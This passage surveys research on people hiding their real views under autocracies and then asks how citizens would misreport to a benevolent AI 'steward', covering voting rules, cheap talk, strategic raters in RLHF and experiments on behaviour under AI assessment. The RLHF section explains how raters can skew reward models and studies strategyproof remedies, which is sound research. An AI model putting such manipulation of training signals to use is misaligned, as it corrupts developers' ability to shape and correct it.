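In 2006, a coincidence let researchers see how people's answers changed when speaking honestly suddenly became riskier. On 25 September, Chinese television announced that the Communist Party had dismissed Chen Liangyu, its chief in Shanghai, and was investigating him for corruption. Most foreign media described the dismissal as part of a power struggle between President Hu Jintao and his predecessor's allies. Chen had been popular as mayor of Shanghai, and many residents had reason to doubt the official account.

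*Lying or Believing* (Jiang and Yang 2015) draws on a national survey that was already under way when the news broke. Interviewers spoke to 119 people in Shanghai before the news and 281 afterwards. None of the questions were about Chen, so Jiang and Yang chose two groups of three questions. The first three were close to loyalty tests, such as whether people agreed that following the government can never be wrong. The other three, which seemed harmless, were about how happy people were, whether courts always agreed with the government on major cases, and which group had benefited most in the past ten years.

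Jiang and Yang reasoned that someone who believed the charges would be glad the party had caught a corrupt official, and more likely to say that officials had benefited most. Someone who thought the case was political would be less happy and more cynical about the courts. Jiang and Yang compared the change in Shanghai with the change in other provinces over the same weeks. They measured it in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers normally vary.

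Expressed support in Shanghai rose by about 0.35 standard deviations. Happiness fell by 0.51 and belief in the independence of the courts by 0.42, while people were no more likely than before to say that officials had benefited most. Jiang and Yang's index of "actual support", which combines the three harmless questions, fell by between 0.5 and 0.6. People in Shanghai became more willing to say that the government was never wrong while they seemed to be losing faith in it.

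After the purge, respondents whose actual support was unusually low for people like them tended to express unusually high support. They also professed more support when the interviewer was older, perhaps because they could more easily mistake an older person for an official. Neither pattern was clear before the purge. These patterns suggest that the two movements did not come only from some people sincerely rallying to the government while others sincerely turned against it.

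The gap was widest among the rich, the university-educated, daily internet users and state employees. They were likely to know the other explanation for Chen's fall, and many could lose a good position by repeating it. Private-sector workers also turned against the purge, but they did not start praising the government.

Happiness is an imperfect measure of political opinion. A resident who believed every charge against Chen might have been unhappy because she was ashamed of her city, and the index would count her as a secret opponent. Jiang and Yang checked that people's mood had not dropped at the same time of year in 2005. In a later online experiment, people who read either the corruption story or the power-struggle story answered largely as predicted. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, criticize researchers in this field for choosing "sensitive"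 and "non-sensitive" questions from prior knowledge without testing the choice. Jiang and Yang did test theirs, on 311 people, but only in 2013. Their study is good evidence that people concealed their views after the purge, but it doesn't show what proportion did.

Jiang and Yang also compared two other surveys, from the spring of 2006 and the spring of 2007, and found that trust in the central government had fallen in Shanghai relative to the rest of China. They think people had become less afraid to admit their resentment. If so, officials in Beijing who watched the polls would have seen reported support rise while real support was falling, and then seen reported support fall because people had become more honest.

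### Putin and Fidel Castro

Frye and colleagues repeated their Russian lists in 2020 and 2021, after the poisoning and arrest of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Support for Putin was now between 9 and 23 points lower on the lists than in direct answers, which could have meant that Russians had grown more afraid. The researchers also ran more of what they call placebo lists, which test the method on someone about whom people have no reason to lie. They had used one in 2015 about Fidel Castro, the former leader of Cuba.

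| Name added to the list | Date | Direct question | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro | March 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| Leonid Brezhnev, former Soviet leader | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Pavel Grudinin, Communist candidate | June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
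| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Artificial deflation is a more likely explanation for Castro's result than a fifth of Russians pretending to admire him. People miss more items as a list gets longer, so the method itself lowers the estimate. If one person in five overlooks a name on the list of four, and nobody does on the list of three, the estimate falls by 20 points even if everyone answers honestly.

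The nine-point gap of 2015 was weak evidence of this by itself. In an earlier memo, published by the scholars' network PONARS Eurasia, the same researchers reported a margin of error for it that included zero. The larger gaps of 2021 were much too big to be due to chance. Frye and colleagues don't know why the problem got worse. Levada had switched from paper forms to tablets, which might have mattered. The choice of names was probably not the cause, because the gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro in June 2022, when the researchers replaced the other politicians with statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level".

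Careless answering cannot explain all of it either. If some people pick a number at random, their answers pull the estimate towards 50 per cent. But Castro's support fell from 56 per cent to 34 per cent, well below 50, so people must have been undercounting, not just guessing.

One rough correction is to subtract Castro's gap from Putin's. For June 2022, this gives an estimate of about 7 points of concealment from the list of historical leaders and slightly below zero from the list of statements. Each estimate could be off by 12 points or more, and the correction assumes that people overlook Putin's name as often as Castro's, but nobody knows whether they do. Taken alone, the later lists would put Putin's popularity 10 to 20 points below the polls. Frye and colleagues think it more plausible that he was about as popular as the polls suggested, but they can't rule out some concealment.

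Navalny's results were different. In March 2021, 22 per cent of people said directly that they supported him, and a list put the figure at 23. If the list undercounted him as it did Castro, his true support was much higher, and some people were hiding it. Most of Putin's supporters could still have been sincere, since only 63 per cent of people claimed to support him that month, and many of the rest could have secretly supported Navalny.

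List experiments can measure changes in support more reliably than levels, provided the undercounting stays constant. Putin's support rose sharply between June 2021 and June 2022, both in list experiments and when people were asked directly, so the invasion of Ukraine probably made him more popular. The political scientist Henry Hale studied an earlier rise, after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, in *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade*. He combined a list experiment with a survey that had interviewed the same people before and after the annexation, and concluded that three-quarters of those who rallied to Putin were misrepresenting their views to some extent. Some who rally because others do may still be sincere, since Reuter, Tertytchnaya and two co-authors found that believing Putin is popular can genuinely increase people's support for him.

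LSE's *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022) describes a similar test of support for the war itself. Its list combined the actions of the armed forces in Ukraine with three domestic issues: payments to poor families, same-sex marriage and measures to prevent abortion. In an online sample of 3,000 Russians, 71 per cent supported the war when researchers asked directly and 61 per cent when they used the list. If people undercounted the items on that list, as Levada's respondents did, the ten-point gap might not reflect any lying. But another team found the opposite problem, artificial inflation, in an online list experiment in Russia. If that happened here too, real support was below 61 per cent.

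### Refusals and missing opinions

The sociologist Grigory Yudin rejects this whole way of measuring support. In *Why the Discussion of Putin's Support Has Lost Its Meaning* (2024), he argues that most Russians respond to autocracy by staying out of politics, not by lying about it, because it is easier to have no political views than to hide them. In his view, people take the question about Putin as a request to show loyalty, and answer as a churchgoer answers an Easter greeting, without consulting a private belief. He thinks that perhaps 5 to 10 per cent are convinced opponents who stay silent only out of fear.

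Przeworski's Comrade Kowalski, who had an opinion but didn't know whether he agreed with it, would fit Yudin's description. List experiments can't detect such people, because the calculation treats everyone as either supporting Putin or not. But Yudin's argument does not explain why people in Shanghai changed their answers in the government's favor within days of a purge. This suggests that even people who improvise their opinions notice when the safe answer changes.

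Yudin also doubts that the people who answer are typical. Levada's interviewers visit people at home, and he points out that those who open the door differ from those who don't. In the surveys of 2020 to 2022, between 43 and 54 per cent of people cooperated. If opponents of the government were more likely to refuse, the results would overstate support even if every respondent was honest, and a list experiment wouldn't correct that.

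People who agree to an interview can still decline to answer particular questions. Shen and Truex's *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) found that people in many autocracies skip questions about the regime no more often than people in democracies do, which might suggest that they aren't afraid of the questions. A reply, *On the Measurement of Preference Falsification Using Nonresponse Rates*, argues that as honesty becomes more dangerous, people become more likely to give the regime's preferred answer, not to say they don't know. Refusing to answer can look suspicious. The Chinese evidence that Li and colleagues review partly supports the reply, since better-educated and richer people refuse less often but falsify more, though some poorer respondents may refuse because they don't understand the question.

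An experiment in Kazakhstan shows that surveillance can at least affect whether people refuse to answer questions. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people online in November 2023, less than two years after the government violently put down mass protests. He reminded some of them that the government could access information about their online activity, assured others that encryption protected their answers, and told the rest neither. He then asked about protest, sanctions against Russia and the war in Ukraine. Of those told neither, between 29 and 32 per cent declined to answer, depending on the question.

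The one-sentence reminder about surveillance raised refusals by 3.3 points on average, mostly on the question about protest. It had no effect on a placebo question about working more than 50 hours a week, so people were not just losing patience with the survey. Refusals rose by about 6 points among people who followed foreign media and about 1 point among the rest. The assurance of privacy had no effect, perhaps because it was too vague or people didn't believe it.

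The effect seems small compared with the gaps in the Chinese surveys, but the experiment measured something narrower. Everyone in it already lived under surveillance, so Karpa could detect only the extra caution that one more reminder produced. He also counted only refusals, so the 3.3 points exclude anyone who responded to the reminder by giving a safer answer.

### How large is the gap?

Blair and colleagues collected the list experiments that researchers had run between 1984 and the end of 2017. In 21 studies of support for authoritarian regimes, people overstated their support by 14.2 points on average. The gap in any particular country could be quite different, since the researchers estimate that a new study of the same kind would have only an even chance of finding a gap between 4.5 and 23.9 points. People concealed much less on many other subjects. On attitudes to gay men and lesbians,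 for example, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero.

Artificial deflation makes people look less supportive on a list than they are, so it may have inflated the 14.2 figure. It can't explain results in which the list figure is higher. The share of people who admitted to selling their votes was 8.4 points higher on lists than when researchers asked them directly. In the Chinese surveys of 2020, only 8 per cent of those unwilling to protest gave fear as the reason when asked directly, but nearly 40 per cent of all respondents did so on the lists. Random answers pull low figures towards 50 per cent, so they could account for some of that increase, but probably not for most of it.

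People therefore do conceal their views, and how much they conceal depends on the place, the topic and how dangerous the moment seems. The extent in any one country is still unknown. In Levada's survey of June 2022, support for Putin was 84, 63 or 55 per cent, depending on how the interviewers asked.

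## Would people misreport to a ruler they do not fear?

The people who answered those surveys lived under governments that could punish them for a wrong answer. An AI steward might never punish anyone for an opinion, and after a few decades people might believe it never would. They could still have other reasons to mislead it.

Suppose the steward is planning a dam and asks a farmer her opinion. Privately she is against it, although it would flood only one small field. She might praise the dam because she fears the steward will cut off her water if she complains. She might praise it because her neighbours want it and would stop helping her at harvest time. She might claim it would ruin her, hoping the steward will move it. Or she might talk about progress and efficiency, which don't interest her, because she has heard that the steward gives better land to farmers who sound modern.

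A person might misreport to the steward because she fears the steward, feels pressure from other people, wants to sway a decision, or has guessed what answer the steward rewards. The steward's benevolence removes at most the fear, and only in people who are convinced the steward is benevolent.

Pressure from other people does not depend on the ruler's character. Nobody threatened the students in Duffy and Lafky's game, but they hid their types because they would have lost money by switching alone. The steward could keep the farmer's answer secret, but if only three farms lie beside the river and the steward cancels the dam, the farmer's neighbours can probably guess who objected.

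Benevolence may even strengthen people's wish to influence a ruler's decisions. A steward that tries to give people what they need will act on what they say, so they can gain by making false statements, whereas nobody has a reason to exaggerate in a petition to a tyrant who ignores petitions.

People's guesses about what the steward rewards can distort their answers even when the guesses are wrong. People also adjust their answers to what they think an AI can do. In an experiment in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a single video of an AI agent's behaviour significantly changed the preferences people then reported, though they were not trying to deceive anyone. Similarly, someone who needs an operation might ask a steward only for painkillers because she assumes it cannot perform the operation.

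### Three people and a budget

The wish to sway decisions is the easiest of these motives to study mathematically. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara want their town to spend 20, 40 and 60 on its parks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each is less happy the further the budget is from their own figure. The steward asks them for their figures and sets the budget at the average.

If all three are honest, the budget is 40. But Ann can report 0, which lowers the average to 33. Cara can then report 100, which raises it to 47. Ben responds by cutting his own report to 20, and the average returns to 40:

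(0 + 20 + 100) / 3 = 40

Now nobody can gain by changing only their own report. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. Ann would like a smaller budget but can't report less than 0, Cara would like a bigger one but can't report more than 100, and Ben has exactly what he wants.

The steward has set the budget it would have set if everyone had been honest, but it is badly wrong about what they want. It thinks that Ann wants no parks at all, that Cara would spend everything on them, and that Ben wants half as much as he really does. If it later let each street decide for itself and relied on these reports, it would close Ann's park.

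Knowing that people exaggerate would not let the steward recover the truth, because the three would have sent the same reports if they had wanted 5, 40 and 90. Anyone who wants less than the final budget reports 0, so pooling occurs again even without fear, and a report of 0 from Ann could mean any figure below 40.

Misreporting can also change the budget itself. If the three wanted 10, 20 and 30, honest reports would average 20, but in equilibrium they would report 0, 0 and 90. The budget would then be 30, as the biggest spender wanted. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) shows that the equilibrium outcome is always unique, and that in a very large population it can differ from the average wish by at most about 21 points out of 100.

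They also point to a real system that works like an average, the French training tax. Firms have to pay the tax but can choose which schools and colleges receive it, so the division of the money is a weighted average of the firms' choices. Firms may split their payment but typically give it all to one institution, as the theory predicts. Small firms do this most often, though they may just want to avoid paperwork.

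Laboratory experiments differ on how much people misreport. Renault and Trannoy cite a 2010 experiment by Marchese and Montefiori in which people misreported only mildly, and the result lay between the honest and the strategic outcome. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) found much more exaggeration. In that experiment, 135 students voted in groups of five for about 80 rounds. Each student had an ideal number between 1 and 100, and earned less the further the group's result was from it. When the result was the average of the votes, most votes were at one end of the scale or the other. But these students could watch one another's votes change on screen and practise over many rounds, and citizens answering a steward might not be able to do either.

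### Why the median works better

The statistician Francis Galton objected in 1907 that averaging gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness". If the steward takes the median (the middle report) instead, the budget is still 40 when everyone is honest, but Cara can no longer raise it by exaggerating. Ben's 40 is the middle report whether she reports 60 or 100. She can change the result only by reporting less than 40, which would lower it. Similarly, Ann wants a smaller budget but can change the result only by reporting more than 40, which would raise it. Ben already has the budget he wants. The same reasoning holds whatever the others report, so the rule is strategyproof.

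Louis and colleagues also tested a milder remedy, used in some figure-skating competitions, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. It worked much less well than the median, and most students still voted for the extremes. Under the median, they voted much closer to their ideal numbers, and the result was on average 2.3 points from what honest votes would have given, compared with 8.5 under the simple average.

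The median rule requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has a favourite figure and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose Cara wants 60 because that is what a bridge costs, and any smaller sum would be wasted. She would then rather the figure be 20 than 40, because less would be wasted. If she honestly reports 60, the median is 40, but if she lies and reports 0, she gets the 20 she prefers.

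Even with single-peaked preferences, the rule removes a reason to lie but gives Cara little reason to tell the truth, because she gets the same budget whether she reports 60 or 100. If her friends admire big spenders, she can report 100 to please them without changing the budget. So a strategyproof rule may leave people more exposed to social pressure, since most of them can give in to it without getting a worse result.

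The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If 51 people slightly prefer to spend nothing and 49 desperately want to spend 100, the median is 0.

### Cheap talk

Votes combine many people's wishes, but a steward will also need individuals to tell it things only they know, such as how much help they need at home. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker's aims differ from the listener's.

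In the standard example, a person's need for help lies between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for 100 hours a month and every value is equally likely. The steward wants to give her exactly the hours she needs, while she would like ten hours more. That difference, 0.1 on the scale, is called the bias. It can arise without meanness or greed, because the steward has other people to help and the person cares more about her own comfort than an impartial ruler can.

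This small conflict prevents people from credibly reporting exact figures. If the steward believed every figure, someone who needed 40 hours would ask for 50. If it subtracted ten hours from every request, she would ask for 60. People can still convey vaguer information, though. In the most informative equilibrium, they in effect say "a little" if they need between 0 and 30 hours and "a lot" if they need between 30 and 100. The steward gives each group its average need, which is 15 hours for "a little" and 65 for "a lot". Someone who needs exactly 30 hours would like 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65, so either answer suits her equally well. Anyone who needs less prefers to say "a little", and anyone who needs more prefers to say "a lot".

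Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, derives the general rule for the dividing lines. If b is the bias and θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the dividing lines in order, then:

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4 in the example. Two intervals fit between 0 and 1, with lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. Three would not fit, because even if the lowest had almost no length, the other two would need 0.4 and 0.8. Dean (2017) shows in *Cheap Talk* that the number of messages, N, must therefore satisfy 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

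| Extra hours the person wants | Most messages that can carry information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1, so the steward learns nothing |

These are upper limits. There is always another equilibrium in which people say anything at all and the steward ignores them.

The bias doesn't benefit the people who have it. They receive an average of 50 hours of help, which matches their average need, but someone who needs 95 hours gets the same 65 as someone who needs 31. Each person would be better off if she could commit to telling the truth before learning how much help she will need.

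As Wolitzky points out, the listener in this model cannot commit in advance to a way of responding. A steward that could commit might do better. It could promise to grant every request up to 90 hours. Someone who needed 40 hours would ask for 50 and get them, and the steward would learn exactly what she needed. No grant would miss a person's need by more than ten hours, whereas under cheap talk some miss by 35. But the steward would have to pay for the extra hours, and people would have to trust it not to use what it learned to cut their hours the next year, a trust that the Soviet factory managers who hid their capacity lacked.

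Asking for comparisons instead of amounts can also help. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who will earn the same from either. The seller always wants the buyer to buy, so she learns nothing from his praise, but he has no reason to lie about which good is better. If he tells her, the chance that she buys rises from a half to two-thirds, and both gain. Similarly, someone who always wants more help might say honestly whether she needs it more at night or in the morning, if her answer doesn't affect the total she receives.

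### Can a cleverer rule stop people from lying?

The median works for budgets because people's preferences about budgets are often single-peaked. In many other decisions, the options have no natural order. Suppose 40 per cent of a region wants a dam, 35 per cent wants canals and 25 per cent wants wells, and the option with the most votes wins. If everyone is honest, the dam wins. But if the supporters of wells prefer canals to a dam, they can vote for canals and get them. The steward would then think that 60 per cent of the region liked canals best.

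Under the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, even a very intelligent steward could design a strategyproof rule, one that never rewards this kind of lie, only by making it a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved the theorem for rules that pick exactly one winner from people's reported rankings without using chance. At least three options must be able to win, and people must be free to rank them in any order, a condition that *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* also states.

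The dictator in the theorem is one of the voters, not the steward. If the steward ignored every report and always built the dam, nobody would have a reason to lie either, but the theorem would not apply because only one option could win. Greater intelligence would not help the steward find an exception, because the proof covers every way of turning rankings into a winner.

The theorem shows only that some voter could gain by lying in some situation. Such situations may be rare, and a voter may need to know a lot about other people's votes to recognise one. To gain by lying, the supporters of wells have to know that wells will lose and that canals are only slightly behind the dam in votes. A steward that published detailed forecasts of public opinion would give them that information.

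The steward can also avoid the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. A simple majority vote is strategyproof when there are only two options, and choosing the median of people's preferred options is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. The steward could also draw one ballot at random and adopt the policy marked on it. Nobody would gain by lying, because their ballot might be the one drawn, but one person with eccentric views could end up choosing the policy for a whole country.

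### Strategic raters in AI training

Companies already combine many people's reported preferences when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose between pairs of answers, and developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people would like them. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores.

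Raters may care how the model turns out. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic once they understand how developers combine their answers. Standard methods in effect use the Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. A rater can therefore help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if she thinks the rival is quite good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that raters may be inattentive or ideologically motivated, and discusses paying raters for truthful answers as one remedy.

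*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters lie to influence the final model. In its framework, every answer has measurable features, and each rater gives each feature a positive or negative weight. The training method estimates these weights from the raters' comparisons and chooses the behaviour with the highest total score. A rater who cares a lot about a feature nearly always chooses the answer that has more of it, while one who cares a little chooses less consistently.

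One of their examples has two raters. Suppose one cares only about speed and the other only about accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both. Answer B scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on accuracy. The first rater would get 0.75 from B and only 0.5 from A, so he pretends to dislike accuracy as much as he likes speed.

| What the speed-lover reports | Total for A | Total for B | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
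| The truth | 1.00 | 0.75 | A |
| That he also dislikes accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can do far more damage, making the result almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose 100 raters each gain 1 point from answer A and nothing from answer B, while one more rater gains nothing from A and a hundredth of a point from B. Answer B also rhymes, which nobody cares about. If the last rater chooses as though rhyme were worth more than 100 points to him, B wins, and the group's total gain falls from 100 points to a hundredth of a point.

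The example depends on letting one rater claim a preference a hundred times as strong as anyone else's. A developer could cap the strength of the preferences the method accepts, but the cap would also prevent people who really do care that much from saying so.

A method that gave raters no reason to lie, known as a strategyproof method, would have its own drawbacks. Kleine Buening and colleagues translate the training problem into a vote and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. They find that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 point to that rater and almost nothing to the others. A compromise answer worth 0.99 to everyone would produce 99 points in total. A method that follows one rater produces about 1 point, and choosing that rater at random doesn't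 help, because every favourite is equally bad for the other 99.

This limit applies to the worst case and does not predict what would usually happen. If most raters agree, following one of them works well. But people fairly often have sharply different favourites and a good compromise available, and finding that compromise is much of what a society would want a steward for.

### The median returns

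Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that avoids the worst case under further assumptions. It estimates each rater's weights, with a margin of error. For each feature, it then takes the median weight across the raters, so an exaggerated weight has no more effect than Cara's report of 100. Finally, it chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

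Raters can still gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates can change which rater is in the middle. The bound on that gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so making four times as many comparisons halves the bound.

The most demanding assumption is that the system can set each feature independently of the others, for example by making answers faster without making them less accurate. If it can, the best setting for each feature is its maximum when the median weight is positive and its minimum when the median weight is negative. Each feature then becomes a vote between two options, to which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply. A steward with a limited budget could not satisfy the assumption, because spending more on schools means spending less on something else.

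The method also needs the median weight to approach the average as the number of raters grows. If 60 per cent of people mildly dislike something and 40 per cent badly want it, the median will be negative and the average positive however many people the developers ask. The guaranteed quality of the result also gets worse as raters are added, unless each rater makes many more comparisons. With a million raters, each would have to make more than a trillion comparisons for the guarantee to be useful. But the method might work far better than guaranteed, and a steward could ask a random sample of people instead of everyone.

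Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask which ways of combining preferences are strategyproof, setting aside how to estimate those preferences. They show that every such method amounts to offering each person a menu and giving her the item she likes best. Other people's reports determine the menu, and her own report cannot add to it. Under the median rule, for example, Cara's menu runs from 20 to 40 when Ann and Ben are honest, and she gets 40.

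They identify two practical methods of this kind. One holds a separate vote on each pair of answers and counts only which answer people prefer, not how strongly. The other, a random dictatorship, picks one rater at random and follows her preference. Ordinary RLHF comes close to a random dictatorship if raters can misstate only which answer they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. If 70 per cent of raters choose one answer, the trained model gives that answer about 70 per cent of the time, as it would if a randomly chosen rater picked the answer each time.

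This result makes RLHF look less vulnerable than the rhyming answer did, because it stops raters from faking strong feelings. But a random dictatorship is strategyproof, so the 1/k limit applies to it too. With the 100 raters who have different favourites, it would almost never find the compromise.

### One person among billions

One objection is that these examples have too few people. If eight billion people reported a figure and the steward took the average, Cara's reporting 100 instead of 60 would move the result by only five billionths of a point. Even a slight dislike of lying would outweigh her gain from that. Renault and Trannoy cite a proof that, because each person has so little effect, averaging satisfies a weaker version of strategyproofness in large groups. Kuran also assumed that a single citizen of a large country has a negligible effect.

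The reply is largely right about collective choices, with two qualifications. First, people can exaggerate together. In a country of ten million, a movement that persuaded a million supporters to report 100 instead of 60 would raise the average by four points. Second, a large population weakens the wish to sway the result, but not social pressure. Cara's neighbours can still make her life unpleasant however many strangers vote, so social pressure is more likely to decide what she says when her vote hardly matters.

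The reply fails for decisions about a person's own share. A steward would decide how much tax each person pays, which treatment she gets and how many hours of help she receives at home, and her own answer may mainly determine the result. The formula for cheap talk depends on the bias but not on the size of the population, so someone who wants ten extra hours can send only two informative messages whether the steward governs a village or the world.

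Her lie would also affect other people. Suppose 100 families each need 40 hours of help a month, and the steward has 4,000 hours to divide in proportion to what they ask for. If half of them ask for 50 hours, they get about 44 each, and the honest half get about 36. The honest families then have a reason to ask for 50 as well. Once they all do, each family gets 40 hours again, but the steward believes the families need 5,000 hours and that it is failing to provide a fifth of them.

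## How do people behave when an AI judges or predicts them?

Employers already use AI to assess job applicants, which puts some applicants in a position a little like that of the farmer who talks about efficiency because she thinks the steward rewards it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies, with 13,342 participants, which found that people claim to be more analytical and less intuitive when the assessor is an AI than when it is a human.

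### Sounding analytical

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Half learned that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and half that a person would. The researchers didn't describe the task, so it gave no hint about which approach would work. People facing the AI rated their approach as more analytical than people facing a human did (6.00 against 5.59 on a scale from 1 to 7) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). People also believed much more strongly that the AI would give weight to analytical traits than that the human would.

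In another study, some people described themselves with no assessor. They rated their analytical approach at 5.42 on average, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. So people adjusted their answers for humans too, but the shift for the AI was more than twice as large.

At least four days later, participants answered the same questions again, many of them for the other kind of assessor. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if a hypothetical employer hired only people scoring above 6, 27 per cent of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. The researchers chose this cut-off themselves, but other cut-offs gave similar patterns. Some people with scores close to 6 would cross the cut-off by chance the second time, so the assessor probably doesn't account for the whole 27 per cent.

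People neither gain nor lose anything by exaggerating their answers on such a scale, so later studies offered a real prize, a place in an exclusive pool of research participants. People ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The score is the sum of the four analytical traits' ranks, from 10 (all four first) to 26 (all four last), so a lower score means a more analytical self-description. The table shows the median scores from four studies of about 1,800 to 2,400 people each.

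| AI assessor | Human assessor | A third group |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 | None |
| 18 | 20 | 20, after considering how they might be wrong about the algorithm |
| 19 | 20 | 21, after writing down why an algorithm might focus on feelings |
| 18 | 20 | 19, when an AI assessed first and a human made the final decision |

The effect disappeared when people questioned their assumptions about the algorithm, and it reversed when they had to explain why it might care about emotions and intuition. This is good evidence that people's guesses about the assessor cause the shift. It also suggests that a steward could not get honest answers just by announcing that it values feelings, because people might then play down their analytical side. The shifts are small, though, and the median for human assessors itself varied between 18 and 20 across studies.

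Some of these answers may be sincere. Someone who tells an AI "I would figure things out logically" may intend to work that way because an AI is judging her. The answers in the ranking task are closer to misreporting, since people had to say which traits described them best, and their traits presumably did not depend on who was asking.

The evidence from real applicants is weaker. Goergen and colleagues posted two versions of an advertisement for an event planner on a freelancing website. Among the 278 applicants, those who saw the version mentioning an AI assessor described themselves as slightly more analytical, but the researchers could not guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned to the versions. In a separate survey of 1,421 job applicants, those who suspected that an algorithm was assessing them reported adapting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

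### Writing captions for ChatGPT

People might also work differently for an AI. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. About half learned that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and the rest learned that a graduate student would. A caption earned a dollar if it ranked in the top 30 per cent for its picture. Because the number of prizes was fixed, workers had no reason to try less hard if they expected a more lenient judge.

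| | ChatGPT as judge | Graduate student as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Average time per caption, in seconds | 85 | 94 |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from human graders, out of 9 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Workers wrote more, spent less time writing and pasted text about twice as often when their captions were judged by ChatGPT rather than by a human, which suggests that more of them used outside help such as a chatbot. ChatGPT preferred the captions written for a human, while human graders slightly preferred the ones written for ChatGPT.

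Almog and colleagues attribute the disagreement to caption length. Human graders gave about one extra point for every additional 100 characters, and ChatGPT gave half a point. Among captions of equal length, both preferred those written for a human. But workers chose how much to write, so comparing captions of equal length leaves out part of the judge's effect. The study shows more clearly that people put their effort into different things depending on the judge than that they did worse work for the AI.

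The researchers suspect that workers wrote short captions for the graduate student because they expected a human to prefer them. If so, the workers guessed wrong, since the human graders rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. Workers judged by a human also said they would be happier with a high score than workers judged by ChatGPT did, with average ratings of 4.41 and 4.09 out of 5. People who want a person's approval as well as the money might therefore put less care into work that a steward judges.

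The experiment, run in November 2024, used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Workers might behave differently if they expect a current model to detect pasted text. When the researchers asked workers whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, 13 said yes. The researchers then offered a dollar to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would flag their captions, and 29 predicted that it would.

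### Teaching an AI to be fair

The AI in the captions experiment judged people but learned nothing from them. Many AI systems learn what people want from their choices, and people who know this might choose differently.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept even $1, but people often reject offers they think are unfair.

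The researchers recruited 217 people to respond to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half from other people. Some participants were told that their choices would train an AI they would play against in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in each round. These participants rejected offers of $1 to $3 more often than those who were told nothing about training.

They may have wanted better offers in the later session. So in a second experiment, with 339 people, the researchers told one group that the AI they were training would play only against other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to play against the AI themselves, and more often than people who were not training an AI.

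Rejecting an unfair offer cost participants little in these experiments. Their bonus was 5 per cent of what they won in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them at most 15 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might accept unfair offers more often if more money were at stake.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same three researchers, found the same pattern in five experiments. People who had trained an AI also kept rejecting unfair offers when they played again, even though they knew their choices would no longer train anything. If a steward waited until people stopped thinking about it, their behavior might still reflect habits it had given them.

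It isn't clear that people were trying to influence the AI. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the team had not asked participants about their motives, and Kool said that "they may not really be thinking about the future consequences". A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), made the selfish strategy different from the fair one. Some participants would later make offers to the AI they were training, so accepting low offers would earn them money and also teach the AI to accept low offers from them. They still rejected unfair offers, which suggests that they were following an intuition about fairness more than a plan.

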